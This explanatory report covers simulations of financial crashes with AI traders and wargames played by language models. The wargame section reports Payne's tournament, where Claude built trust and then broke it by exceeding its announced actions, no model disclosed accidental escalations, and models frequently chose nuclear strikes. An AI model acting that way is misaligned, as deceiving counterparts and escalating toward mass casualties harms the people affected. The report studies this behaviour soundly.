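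The fundamental traders' combined demand, when the price is P and the supposed value is V, is

κ₁(V − P) + κ₂(V − P)³.

Because of the cubed term, they hardly react to a small discount but buy heavily at a large one. Momentum traders compute a running average M of recent price changes, and their demand is β tanh(γM). This demand rises with the trend but levels off, since real trend followers have limited money and are somewhat afraid of losing it.

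To *calibrate* such a model is to choose its parameters so that the simulated prices resemble real ones. Gao and colleagues used order-book data from 3 to 6 May 2010 and compared four properties: how common extreme price changes are, how volatile the price is, how far one change predicts the next, and how far large changes follow other large changes. They combined these into one distance,

D = w₁ΔHill + w₂ΔV + w₃ΔACF₁ + w₄ΔACF₂,

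where each Δ is the gap between the simulated and the real value of one property. A property gets a larger weight w if it varies little from sample to sample in the real data. They adjusted seven parameters to make D small. Since each simulation takes time, they first trained a machine-learning model to predict which settings were worth trying, then searched a grid around the best ones.

The fit was good by the standards of the field, and a statistical test did not reject the model on any of the four days. But the model had a few clear misses. On 3 May, for example, no simulated run had a volatility within the 95 per cent confidence interval of the real figure.

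For the crash, Gao and colleagues calibrated the model to the morning of 6 May only, and added a large seller modelled on the one that American regulators had identified. At 14:30 this seller starts to unload 120,000 contracts. Every 12 seconds it sells enough to make up 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The crash then unfolded in stages:

1. For almost eleven minutes the market makers bought most of what the seller sold, and the price fell by 2.6 per cent. The selling itself raised the trading volume, so the seller's rule made it sell faster.
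2. At 14:40:50 many market makers reached their limits. They stopped quoting and began to sell their holdings, mostly to other market makers, who then reached their own limits. Regulators had called this passing-on the "hot-potato" effect.
3. In the next 90 seconds the price fell by more than 4 per cent. For a while nobody was bidding at all.
4. The discount grew large enough for fundamental traders to absorb the selling. After about a minute at the bottom, the price rebounded.

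The simulated market fell about 7 per cent in total from 14:30, as the real one did, and the sale took about 17 minutes, compared with 20 in reality. Bids disappeared and the gap between buying and selling prices widened, as in 2010.

Because the calibration left out the afternoon, this match is better evidence than a curve fitted to the crash itself. But Gao and colleagues tuned several things until the crash looked right, including the seller's parameters and the market makers' limit, which they raised from 5,000 to 7,000 contracts. The simulated sale was also 60 per cent larger than the real one, which the regulators' report put at 75,000 contracts. The supposed value V, towards which the price rebounds, is a smoothed version of the prices recorded that same day, and no such record would exist for a future crash.

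### What made the crash deeper

Gao and colleagues then reran the crash many times, changing one setting at a time, and measured the largest fall after 14:00.

A faster sale deepened the crash up to a pace of about 5 per cent of trading volume, but beyond that the depth hardly changed. The seller had a fixed amount to sell, and once the price was low enough, fundamental traders would buy all of it. If the model is right, slowing the sale from 9 to 5 per cent of volume would have done very little to limit the 2010 crash.

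Raising the market makers' limit made the crash worse up to about 8,000 contracts, because each market maker had more to sell off on reaching the limit. Above 8,000, the crash became milder because fewer market makers reached the limit, and with no limit there was no crash. Gao and colleagues used a limit of 7,000 in their main simulation, close to the value that produced the worst crash.

The third influential setting was how often fundamental traders could act. When they could trade as often as the market makers, the crash shrank to a small dip. This suggests a cause of the crash but not a practical way to prevent it, because real investors who study what a company is worth don't trade ten times a second.

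Gao and colleagues suggest that policymakers could cap the holdings of high-frequency market makers, but lowering the cap to soften a large crash might cause more small ones. Earlier researchers had counted more than 18,000 *mini flash crashes* in American shares between 2006 and 2011. Gao and colleagues simulated such events by cutting the number of market makers from 20 to five and adding traders who occasionally send a burst of orders. In one run, the price fell by 0.8 per cent in nine seconds. These events were rarer when market makers had a higher limit on their holdings.

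The model also has only one market. In 2010, arbitrageurs bought the falling futures and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the crash to the stock market. To study how a crash spreads, a regulator would need a model with at least two linked markets, which Gao and colleagues leave for later work.

### Why a matching crash is weak evidence

Imagine two simulated markets in which every fall of 1 per cent sets off sales that lower the price by another 0.2 per cent. In the second market, some funds also have standing instructions to sell everything once the price is down 5 per cent, and their combined sale would by itself lower the price by another 4 per cent. A shock of 2.4 per cent leads to a fall of 3 per cent in either market. As long as no fall reaches 5 per cent, the two markets produce the same prices, so they can't be told apart using data from such periods, however much there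 is. A shock of 4.8 per cent leads to a fall of 6 per cent in the first market and 11 per cent in the second.

Real models have the same problem, because very different traders can generate realistic prices. Gao and colleagues mention a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder, whose simulated traders acted at random and could neither plan nor learn. Prices still tended towards the level that economic theory predicts. Gode and Sunder argued that some regularities of markets may come more from the rules of the exchange than from the traders' behaviour. Later models used a handful of fixed trading rules and produced fat tails (more extreme price changes than a bell curve allows) and clustered volatility. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes TwinMarket, a simulation with up to 1,000 language-model investors that produced both patterns too. If random traders, fixed rules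 and language models can all pass much the same tests, passing them is poor evidence that a model's traders behave like real ones.

Gao and colleagues' calibration shows how little prices can reveal about traders' behaviour. One parameter sets the strength of the short-term momentum traders, and so governs how much imitative selling follows a shock. Its estimated value was 0.025 on 3 May, 0.681 on 4 May, 0.055 on 5 May and 0.988 on 6 May, though the model fit about equally well each day. The four price properties probably constrain this parameter only weakly, since real traders are very unlikely to have become 27 times as responsive to trends overnight. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that some of their parameters were unstable and that four days of data limit how far the model generalises.

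Records of who held what are more informative than prices, and they exist for 2010 because researchers had data identifying every participant in the E-mini market. The simulated market makers bought first, sold later and then withdrew, as the real ones did. But Gao and colleagues had written the limit and the withdrawal into the rules after the regulators described them. The simulation shows that this behaviour is enough to produce a crash of the right size and speed, but not that market makers would behave the same way next time, when they may have new software and limits.

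*Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of language-model traders, treats agent-based simulation of flash crashes as a tool for generating hypotheses. A supervisor who had run such a simulation in 2009 might have thought to ask market makers what they would do on reaching their limits, though the supervisor would not have learned the probability of a flash crash.

### Investors that learn and investors that reason

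The traders described so far follow rules that a programmer wrote. AI investors arrive at their behaviour in other ways. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a research bulletin of the European Central Bank, summarises experiments that tested whether the way they arrive at it matters. Several AI agents hold shares in the same mutual fund, and each decides independently whether to redeem its shares, that is, to sell them back to the fund.

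If the fund's investments are bad enough, it fails whatever the investors do. If they are good enough, it survives even when everyone redeems, so nobody has a reason to. Between these extremes, the outcome depends on what investors expect each other to do, as in a bank run. Each investor does best to stay if they expect the others to stay, and to leave first if they don't. Both outcomes are possible, and theory doesn't predict which will occur.

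Some of the investors used *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate Q of what each action earns, and after each attempt moves it part of the way towards the result:

Q ← Q + α(reward − Q).

Anand and colleagues found that all these investors redeemed, even when strong fundamentals gave them no reason to. They explain this by the *hot stove effect*, named after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. Suppose redeeming always pays 1, while staying pays 1.2 in 19 cases out of 20 and nothing when the fund fails. Staying is the better choice because it pays 1.14 on average. But if an agent with α = 0.2 has learned this value correctly and then experiences one failure, its estimate drops to 0.91. It now prefers to redeem, and while it redeems it gets no new evidence that staying usually pays more.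 Once many agents prefer to redeem, their redemptions can cause the fund to fail.

The other investors were language models that reasoned from a description of the situation instead of learning from repeated payoffs. They never redeemed when the fundamentals were strong. When the fundamentals were intermediate, some redeemed and others didn't, although they were identical and had the same instructions. Anand and colleagues had a language model read each investor's written reasoning and found that the investors had formed different beliefs about what the others would do.

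Kohli cites a 2025 study which found that the stated reasoning of language-model traders does not reliably reflect why they acted. But the explanation has a second source of support. Theory predicts that investors will agree more easily if each receives slightly different private information about the fund, because this gives them a basis for choosing between the two outcomes. When Anand and colleagues supplied such signals, the language models' beliefs converged and they took the same action, while the Q-learning investors ignored the signals and kept redeeming. Agreement does not guarantee safety, because investors may all agree to redeem.

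The fund, the payoffs and the fundamentals were the same for both groups, so the difference between the crises came from the choice of agent. A supervisor who had simulated only Q-learning investors would have prepared for runs on sound funds, while one who had simulated only language models would have prepared for erratic withdrawals from doubtful ones. The experiment is a deliberately simple game, so the supervisor can't use it to determine which group resembles the software that investors will use. Trading firms commonly use reinforcement learning, as Anand and colleagues note, and private investors increasingly ask language models for advice, so a real fund could face both at once.

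### Markets of similar AI traders

Evidence on whether language models herd is mixed. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, experiments at the US Federal Reserve found that language-model agents followed one another less than human subjects did and relied mostly on their own information. Other simulations found that traders with similar prompts behaved alike. These results are compatible because many copies of an agent may sell together after reading the same news, even if each ignores the other agents and so isn't herding in the strict sense.

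Kohli built the most thoroughly calibrated of the 2026 models discussed here, a simulation of conversational agents that manage people's savings. Every agent forms a view of 20 shares, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk and trades. Its view combines an element common to all language models, an element specific to its provider and an element specific to its client. However many clients there are, the effective number of independent decision-makers approaches

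1 / ((1 − h)(ρ + (1 − ρ)H)).

Here h is the share of the variation in views that comes from the client, and ρ is the share of the remaining variation that is common to all providers. H measures concentration among providers, from close to 0 for a market of many small providers to 1 for a monopoly. In September 2026 one provider accounted for 80.5 per cent of worldwide chatbot use, which gives H = 0.66. With ρ at 0.48 and h at 0.4, the formula gives 2.0, so millions of agents would hold views about as varied as those of two independent investors. Even with H at zero, the formula would give only 3.5.

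*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) finds that shared behaviour among language models can leave a risk in their combined actions that diversification cannot remove. In Kohli's simulations, however, the concentration of providers had almost no effect on falls in the whole market. A shared opinion mostly made the agents sell one share to buy another, so they crowded into the same shares while the total they had invested stayed about the same. Kohli points out that an earlier simulation of correlated language-model traders had only one asset. With one asset, a shared opinion can only lead to buying or selling the whole market.

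The automatic risk check did cause market-wide selling. Some agents cut their holdings when volatility rises, and some halve them after a loss of more than 15 per cent, so a fall makes many of them reduce all their holdings at the same time. Kohli measured this by the five-day fall caused by the agents' own trades in the worst 1 per cent of periods. This fall was 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as with a traditional automated adviser that held identical views but reviewed each client only once every 21 trading days. Spreading clients across more providers changed it by 0.2 per cent. Varying the risk limits, spreading trades over several days and adding a brake on the agents' combined trading reduced it by 63 per cent, with no measurable cost to clients.

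This disagreement is useful to a regulator because one model suggests focusing on the number of AI providers and the other on the selling rules. The disagreement also depends on the assumption that opinions mainly shift money between shares. If language models agreed that clients should leave the stock market altogether, concentration among providers would presumably matter more.

Kohli's sources include the measured market shares of AI providers, the correlation between different models, how often private investors trade, and share returns from 1990 to 2022. None of these data come from a market in which AI agents manage a large part of the money. Kohli estimates that if AI agents had held 10 per cent of the market in 2020, they would have deepened that year's crash by about 8.6 percentage points. But the simulation adds the effect of their sales to 2020 prices, which already reflect a good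 deal of forced selling by real funds. The agents might have replaced some of those sellers instead of adding to them.

Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, look for similarity one stage before the forecast. In their model, each trader turns the state of the market into a set of internal features, then computes a forecast from them. Two traders with similar features may make different forecasts on ordinary days and still overlook the same things. Qiu and Han propose an experiment that bears on the problem of the two markets with identical prices. It would compare two groups of traders whose forecasts differ equally on average, but whose internal features are similar in one group and varied in the other. They expect the groups to behave alike in calm markets and to diverge under large shocks.

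So far the experiment is only a design, as the draft states hypotheses but reports no numerical results. The planned calibration takes more account of stress than is usual, because it includes price impact in the most volatile 5 per cent and 1 per cent of periods. But it uses eight statistics to set eight parameters, so even a perfect fit would not test the model. None of the eight statistics describes how AI traders interpret the market, which is what the experiment is about.

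*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) instead feeds the recorded decisions of actual language models into an agent-based market, which reduces the guesswork about how agents would behave. It looks for the number of agents at which correlated decisions cause a crash. The paper also cites a finding that ten language-model forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. If that study defined independence as Kohli does, the average correlation between the forecasters was about 0.68.

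| Model | Traders | What the data determine | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anand and colleagues | Q-learning agents or language models in one fund | Nothing, as it is a stylised game | The type of agent decides whether there is a run |
| Kohli | Savers' agents built on a few language models, 20 shares | Provider shares, correlation between models, share returns | Shared selling rules deepen crashes, shared models hardly do |
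| Qiu and Han | AI traders with similar or varied internal features, one asset | Price and order-flow statistics, including volatile periods | Hypotheses only |
| *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* | Language-model traders | The decisions of real language models | Correlated decisions become a crash above a certain number of agents |

A recorded decision goes out of date when the provider releases a new model, and models may decide differently with real money at stake. The obvious check is to measure herding among AI agents in live markets. Suitable measures exist, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that applied them to live trading by AI agents, and none that recorded coordination across firms.

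### What central banks are simulating

In her April 2026 letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, Breeden said the Bank of England was developing simulations with foreign partners to find out when AI traders might herd and so amplify a crisis. The work could also explore remedies, such as giving trading agents objectives that take account of public policy. In a speech on 30 June, she warned that agents reacting in unison could amplify volatility and might require new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*).

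That same June, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, announced a joint project with the Bank of England and the German Bundesbank. *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which some asset managers follow fixed rules and others are language models. Researchers will study how these models interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. Given the redemption experiment, comparing types of agent in the same market seems like the right design. BIS lists the project as ongoing, and its description contains no findings yet.

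Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, returned to the subject in a speech on 11 November 2026, which the Bank published as *Principals and Agents*. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports his warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, meaning the willingness of others to buy and sell at any moment. A single simulation is unlikely to cover all three, because collusion requires agents that learn from each other over many rounds, while the loss of liquidity requires market makers that can withdraw, as in the simulated flash crash. Anand and colleagues distinguish collusion from their own result, in which coordination made all the agents worse off.

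The Bank has also run a simulation in which real firms took the place of programmed agents. In its first *system-wide exploratory scenario*, which ended in November 2024, about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms worked out what they would do in a sudden, severe market shock. The Bank combined their answers, assessed how their actions would affect one another, and put the results back to the firms in a second round. The Bank found that some funds were counting on short-term loans that their banks said they would not provide in such a crisis. No firm could have discovered this mismatch by testing itself, and a modeller would have had to guess it.

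That exercise was not about AI, and neither is the second, which the Bank launched in December 2025 to examine private equity and private credit. The Treasury Committee had asked for AI-specific stress tests, and Breeden replied that the Bank was analysing AI scenarios so that its wider stress testing, including the system-wide exercises, would take account of them.

Asking firms directly works because the people who answer are more or less the people who would decide in a real crisis, though they would then have minutes to decide instead of weeks. This stops working when a firm hands its trading to an AI agent. Its managers can report the agent's instructions and limits, but they may not know what it would do in market conditions it has never traded in. To answer the Bank's questions, they would have to run the agent through the scenario together with the other firms' agents.

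## Wargaming crises with AI players

Military planners have long used *wargames*, structured simulations of conflict, to put several players through the same crisis. The players make decisions, and rules or umpires determine the results. Nearly all the players used to be people, but researchers now use language models instead, and several of these games have ended in nuclear strikes. It is still disputed whether the strikes reveal something about the models, the texts they learned from, or only the games.

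### What a wargame contains

A wargame begins with a *scenario*, which sets out the crisis. The *roles* determine whom each player represents and what that person is trying to achieve. The *moves* are the players' decisions, which they pick from a menu or describe in their own words. *Adjudication* determines the consequences of the moves, which become the situation for the next round.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a game that 214 national security experts played in 48 teams. In the scenario, an American carrier group faces a large number of small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The players play senior officials advising the US president, whose priorities are, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. In the first move, they recommend a response and decide how freely the crew may use a new AI-guided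 weapon. The outcome is scripted, so whatever they recommend, the president uses the weapon, it misfires, and it causes casualties among the Chinese militia. In the second move, the players respond to a China that wants either to escalate or to keep the status quo. In less scripted games, umpires work through the players' orders between rounds and decide what happens.

Organisers run some wargames to train people and others to answer a question. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that the second kind is a way to study human judgment under uncertainty and competitive pressure. They care less about what the players decide than about how and why they decide it. An analyst may want to know which intelligence reports the players ignored, or whether being in a team made them more aggressive. The discussion after the game is therefore essential,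 because that is when the players explain their reasoning.

A wargame can't show how often wars occur. The organisers start the players in a crisis because they want to study one, so the game has no nominal distribution. If 12 of the 48 teams had opened fire, that would be evidence about how such experts respond to that scenario. But the probability of a war also depends on how often such a confrontation arises, which the game doesn't measure.

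### Experts and models in the same game

Lamparth and colleagues also gave the Taiwan Strait game to three OpenAI models. In each simulated game, one model wrote the discussion for all six members of a team and then chose the team's actions. The researchers ran 80 games per model and compared how often the models and the experts chose each of 21 actions.

| Players | Actions chosen about as often as by experts | Aggressive second move after an aggressive first | Aggressive second move after a de-escalatory first |
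|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 | 100% | 86% |

"About as often" here means the difference was not statistically significant. By this measure, GPT-3.5, the oldest and least capable of the three models, matched the experts most closely. The last column suggests that the experts were more likely than the models to stay restrained after a restrained start, though the margins of error there are 8 to 15 percentage points.

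The models were more aggressive than the experts in some ways but not all. All three were more inclined to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon choose targets automatically. In the oddest result, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when Lamparth and colleagues included the president's priorities in the briefing, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation.

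In the simulated discussions, the imaginary officials made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when instructed to, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath, made no statistically significant difference to any model's choices. By Panda and Reddie's account of what wargames are for, this is a more serious failure than any mismatch in the table, because an analyst can't use such players to study how people with different convictions persuade one another.

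Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had already run a wargame without human players. In each run, copies of a single model played eight imaginary nations over 14 simulated days. Each day the nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes, and another language model summarised the consequences. All five models tested showed some escalation, often through arms races, and in rare cases a nation launched a nuclear weapon.

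### Payne's nuclear tournament

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, designed a longer two-player game and ran it with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded by newer models. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two imaginary nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had 1,944 warheads and 16 army divisions, while State Beta had 347 warheads and 140 divisions.

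In every turn, each model goes through three phases:

1. *Reflection*: it assesses the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own ability to predict.
2. *Forecast*: it predicts the opponent's next action and states how confident it is.
3. *Decision*: it announces what it intends to do, then chooses what it will really do, which may be different.

The text from each phase becomes part of the input to the next, so a model can't decide first and write its assessment afterwards. Both players move at the same time, and neither sees the other's announcement until the following turn. They choose from 30 actions, described to them only in words. Payne assigned each action a hidden value for scoring.

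| Part of the menu | Number of actions | Range | Hidden values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concessions | 8 | Complete surrender to a symbolic gesture | −95 to −5 |
| Status quo | 1 | Return to pre-crisis positions | 0 |
| Non-nuclear pressure | 11 | Formal protest to all-out conventional war | 3 to 100 |
| Nuclear threshold | 5 | Hint at nuclear weapons to one battlefield strike | 125 to 450 |
| Nuclear campaign | 4 | Strike on a homeland base to final warning | 575 to 950 |
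| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | Attack on the capital and population centres | 1,000 |

The AI players never used any of the eight concessions in 21 games. The mildest action they took, a return to pre-crisis positions, made up about 7 per cent of all actions. Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, when the side holding more territory would win, but half of them ended well before the deadline because one side won outright.

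| Model | Wins without deadline | Wins with deadline | Reached 450 or more | Reached 850 or more | Reached 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

The win counts exclude games that models played against themselves, but the percentages include them. Claude usually built trust and then broke it. At low levels of conflict, its actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. In 70 per cent of the cases where it chose an action with a value between 200 and 500, it went further than it had announced.

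GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between the two kinds of game. It reached 450 in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. In one game with a 20-turn limit, it held back for 18 turns, then ordered several nuclear strikes on the 19th. Gemini had just predicted an all-out conventional attack, on the grounds that GPT-5.2's threats had so far been empty. A developer who had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have concluded that it was cautious.

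The deadline may not fully explain the change, because Payne built deadlines into particular scenarios instead of adding them to otherwise identical ones. The scenarios with deadlines also had more frightening briefings. One warned of an imminent nuclear attack and said that success required "decisive nuclear action". Another said that the player's government faced overthrow and that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of time from the rest of the scenario.

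### What the 95 per cent counts

Reports differ on what the study's best-known figure, 95 per cent, measures. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the figure to threats in its headline but later quotes Payne applying it to battlefield strikes. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games.

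In Payne's paper, both sides at least hinted at nuclear weapons in 20 of 21 games. At least one side reached 450 or more, which Payne calls tactical use, in 20 games as well. The only game without tactical use was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side did more than hint.

The figure therefore refers to battlefield use, but it may be slightly too high. Two of the actions above 450 are threats to destroy cities, so a player who made such a threat without first using a weapon would count as having used one. Payne mentions three cases in which a player threatened a strategic strike before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these happened in three different games, and nobody in them used a weapon later, the true count would be 17 games, or 81 per cent.

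The share of games also looks more alarming than the share of decisions. An average game had about 31 actions, counting both players. If each action had a 9 per cent chance of reaching 450, independently of the others, the share of games with at least one such action would be

1 − 0.91³¹ ≈ 95%.

An online critique, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, puts nuclear use at no more than 11 per cent of actions, even for the most aggressive model. Fairly rare choices can still produce nuclear use in nearly every game if the games are long enough, although the calculation that shows this assumes independent decisions, and real decisions in a crisis are not independent.

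Another popular figure is less accurate. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a summary for general readers, reports that opponents de-escalated 25 per cent of the time after a tactical nuclear strike. In the paper, that percentage covers all nuclear-level actions, including hints. For actions of 450 or more, the paper gives 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent (four of 28 cases) in another.

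### How the rules reward escalation

Each turn, territory moves to the side whose action has the higher value, in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points wins the game. In Claude's game against itself, one copy was 3.95 points behind on the fifth turn. It won two turns later by threatening the other side's cities, an action worth 850, while its opponent threatened only military forces, worth 350. Even an attack on cities can win, because it counts as mutual destruction only if both sides launch one in the same turn.

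No model ever made a concession. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may make giving way harder to learn than escalating. But under the game's rules a concession nearly always loses territory. The briefings also discouraged concessions, for instance by warning that allies would defect if the player backed down. A player who took the game at face value would have had little reason to concede.

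Payne also added accidents to represent mistakes and technical failures. When a player chose a nuclear-level action, the computer had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. Only the affected player knew that it was an accident. Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that the escalation was unintended.

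*strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that these accidents could only make a crisis worse and that Payne's totals for each model include them. Three players reached strategic nuclear war, but only Gemini chose it. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and battlefield strikes in the other, and accidents turned both into attacks on cities. The critique is right that these two cases are no evidence that GPT-5.2 was willing to destroy cities, and Payne's paper makes the same distinction elsewhere. Accidents are still reasonable to simulate because they happen in real crises. An analyst should include them when estimating how a crisis might end but exclude them when measuring what a model prefers.

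### Three explanations of the escalation

Payne looks for the cause mainly in the models. The best evidence is that models behaved differently under the same rules. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond a hint. The type of agent also determined the outcome in the European Central Bank's experiment with mutual-fund investors.

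Payne hypothesizes that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward the answers that people prefer. On this view, the training sets a high threshold for escalation rather than forbidding it, and the model can cross that threshold when it faces certain defeat. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this explanation directly, because the training details are secret. Payne also suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962.

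Panda and Reddie suggest that the escalation plausibly comes from the texts that models learn from, though they have not tested this. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, and much less has been published about how to end a nuclear war or accept a defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. They voice their doubts in private meetings whose records rarely become training data, so a model would learn the threats without the doubts. This explanation doesn't account for the differences between models, since the big developers presumably train on much the same strategic literature.

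League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that AI players escalate in wargames because of how the games are designed. Both work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They had AI players lead two nuclear-armed nations, Red and Blue, through a crisis over an old border dispute. The players described their moves freely and set their own goals. They avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third set-up, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

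League and Dawson ran each set-up only a few times and stress that this can't settle the matter. Still, a rough calculation suggests that their first two set-ups were probably less prone to nuclear use than Payne's game. If the true rate were 95 per cent, as in Payne's tournament, three runs would all avoid nuclear use only about one time in 8,000. The effect of Red's instruction is less certain. Suppose three runs without it all avoided nuclear use and three runs with it all led to nuclear use. If the instruction made no difference, the three nuclear runs would still all fall in the second group one time in 20.

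Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, provide further evidence that the set-up affects escalation. They repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with one small model, Mistral-7B, and ran each version ten times. When they asked the model to write down ideas for de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent and its nuclear strikes stopped. The request added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, reduced the score by up to 48 per cent. The nations still escalated somewhat over the 14 days in every version.

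The three explanations are compatible. The training texts could supply the arguments for escalation, later training could determine how readily a model acts on them, and the game's objectives could determine whether those arguments seem relevant. League and Dawson state their hypothesis more strongly, as "a function of game objectives, not model disposition", but that version is hard to reconcile with Payne's results, in which GPT-5.2 and Claude had the same objectives in the scenario about allies and responded very differently.

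### An experiment to separate the causes

League and Dawson's game differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Its players had no menu of actions and, at first, no assigned goal. League and Dawson propose to vary these two features separately while keeping the scenario and the model version fixed. Existing games cover three of the four combinations.

| | Players set their own goals | The game sets a goal |
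|---|---|---|
| Moves in the players' own words | League and Dawson's first two set-ups: no nuclear use | League and Dawson's third set-up: nuclear use |
| Moves from a menu | Not yet tried in these studies | Payne: at least one side reached 450 in 20 of 21 games |

If escalation comes from the goal, it should be common in the right-hand column and rare in the left. If it comes from the menu, it should be common in the bottom row. Players might escalate simply because the menu reminds them that nuclear strikes are available. The goal and the menu could also reinforce each other, in which case escalation would be especially common in the bottom right cell.

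The experiment would take a few hundred runs. With 100 runs in each cell, the standard error of the difference between two cells is at most 7 percentage points, so a rise from 20 to 60 per cent would be easy to detect. League and Dawson want to run the model on their own computers, since a company may update its model halfway through a study. But this would rule out the newest commercial models, which may be the ones officials consult.

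The result would show how much the game contributes, at least for that model and scenario. It couldn't distinguish between Payne's explanation and Panda and Reddie's, because a single model has only one set of training texts and one course of later training. To test those explanations, researchers need models trained on the same texts but given different later training. Rivera and colleagues tested one such pair, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base, a version without reinforcement learning from human feedback. GPT-4-Base escalated more than any of the other four models, according to Elbaum and Panter's summary.

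This fits the idea that models learn to escalate from texts and that later training restrains it. But other differences confound the comparison. GPT-4-Base is worse at following instructions, and it could handle less text, so Rivera and colleagues had to leave the history of past actions out of its prompts.

### A thousand runs of the same player

An AI player can play hundreds of games in hours, while human teams need months to play dozens. The extra games measure that player's behavior more precisely, but they can't show whether the player is biased. League and Dawson compare this to a butcher who weighs the same steak a hundred times with a thumb on the scale and gets a very precise but wrong weight.

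Let h be the share of human leaders who would use a nuclear weapon in a given situation, and m the share of a model's runs that end in nuclear use. An analyst who estimates h from N runs of the model has an expected squared error of

(m − h)² + m(1 − m)/N.

More runs shrink only the second term. If m is 60 per cent and h is 20 per cent, the typical error is about 43 percentage points after ten runs and 40 after a thousand. The analyst can calculate the second term from the runs, but the first depends on h, which cannot be estimated from them. The standard error in a crash simulation has the same limitation when the simulator leaves out a shared cause.

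Human players are also biased, but their biases differ, so some, though not all, cancel out across 48 teams. Lamparth and colleagues note that their experts leaned towards an American perspective, and League and Dawson note that people in a game are keener to act than real leaders are. An organiser can find some of these biases by recruiting different people.

One way to check AI players for bias is to vary the developer, the version and the prompt. League and Dawson would also vary the language, because models prompted in the language of a country with a controlled press tend to give answers friendlier to its government. If the results differ, at least some of the players must be biased as stand-ins for people. The players may still share a bias if the results agree. The finding that ten language-model forecasters were worth about 1.4 independent ones suggests this danger is real.

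League and Dawson see an advantage in specifying an AI player's background in the prompt, which nobody can do with a human expert. But in the Taiwan Strait game, describing players as pacifists or sociopaths had no measurable effect. The models in that game are now old, and each played six people at once, so newer models with one role each may do better. An analyst should check whether the background affects a player's decisions before relying on it.

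### Players who remember the answer

A model may also repeat the historical outcome of a crisis because that outcome was in its training data. League and Dawson ran Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier. They connect this with a finding by researchers at MIT and Boston University that language models do worse at familiar tasks when the usual assumptions no longer hold. That finding suggests that the models partly reproduce their training data.

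If AI players only recite what happened in past crises, a wargame would be almost useless for studying future ones, which will differ. League and Dawson propose to test when models do this. They would start with a historical crisis exactly as it happened, change more and more of the facts, and record when the model stops following history. They expect that a model with detailed information about the state of the game will be more likely to depart from history.

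Payne's game is open to the same suspicion. Alpha's president is young, charismatic and Harvard-educated, with early failures in foreign policy, and Beta's leader is an unpredictable party veteran of humble origins. Any model trained on accounts of the Cuban missile crisis could recognise them as Kennedy and Khrushchev. Payne replies that models repeating the Cold War would have managed the crisis carefully and avoided nuclear use, whereas these models used nuclear weapons and behaved differently from one another.

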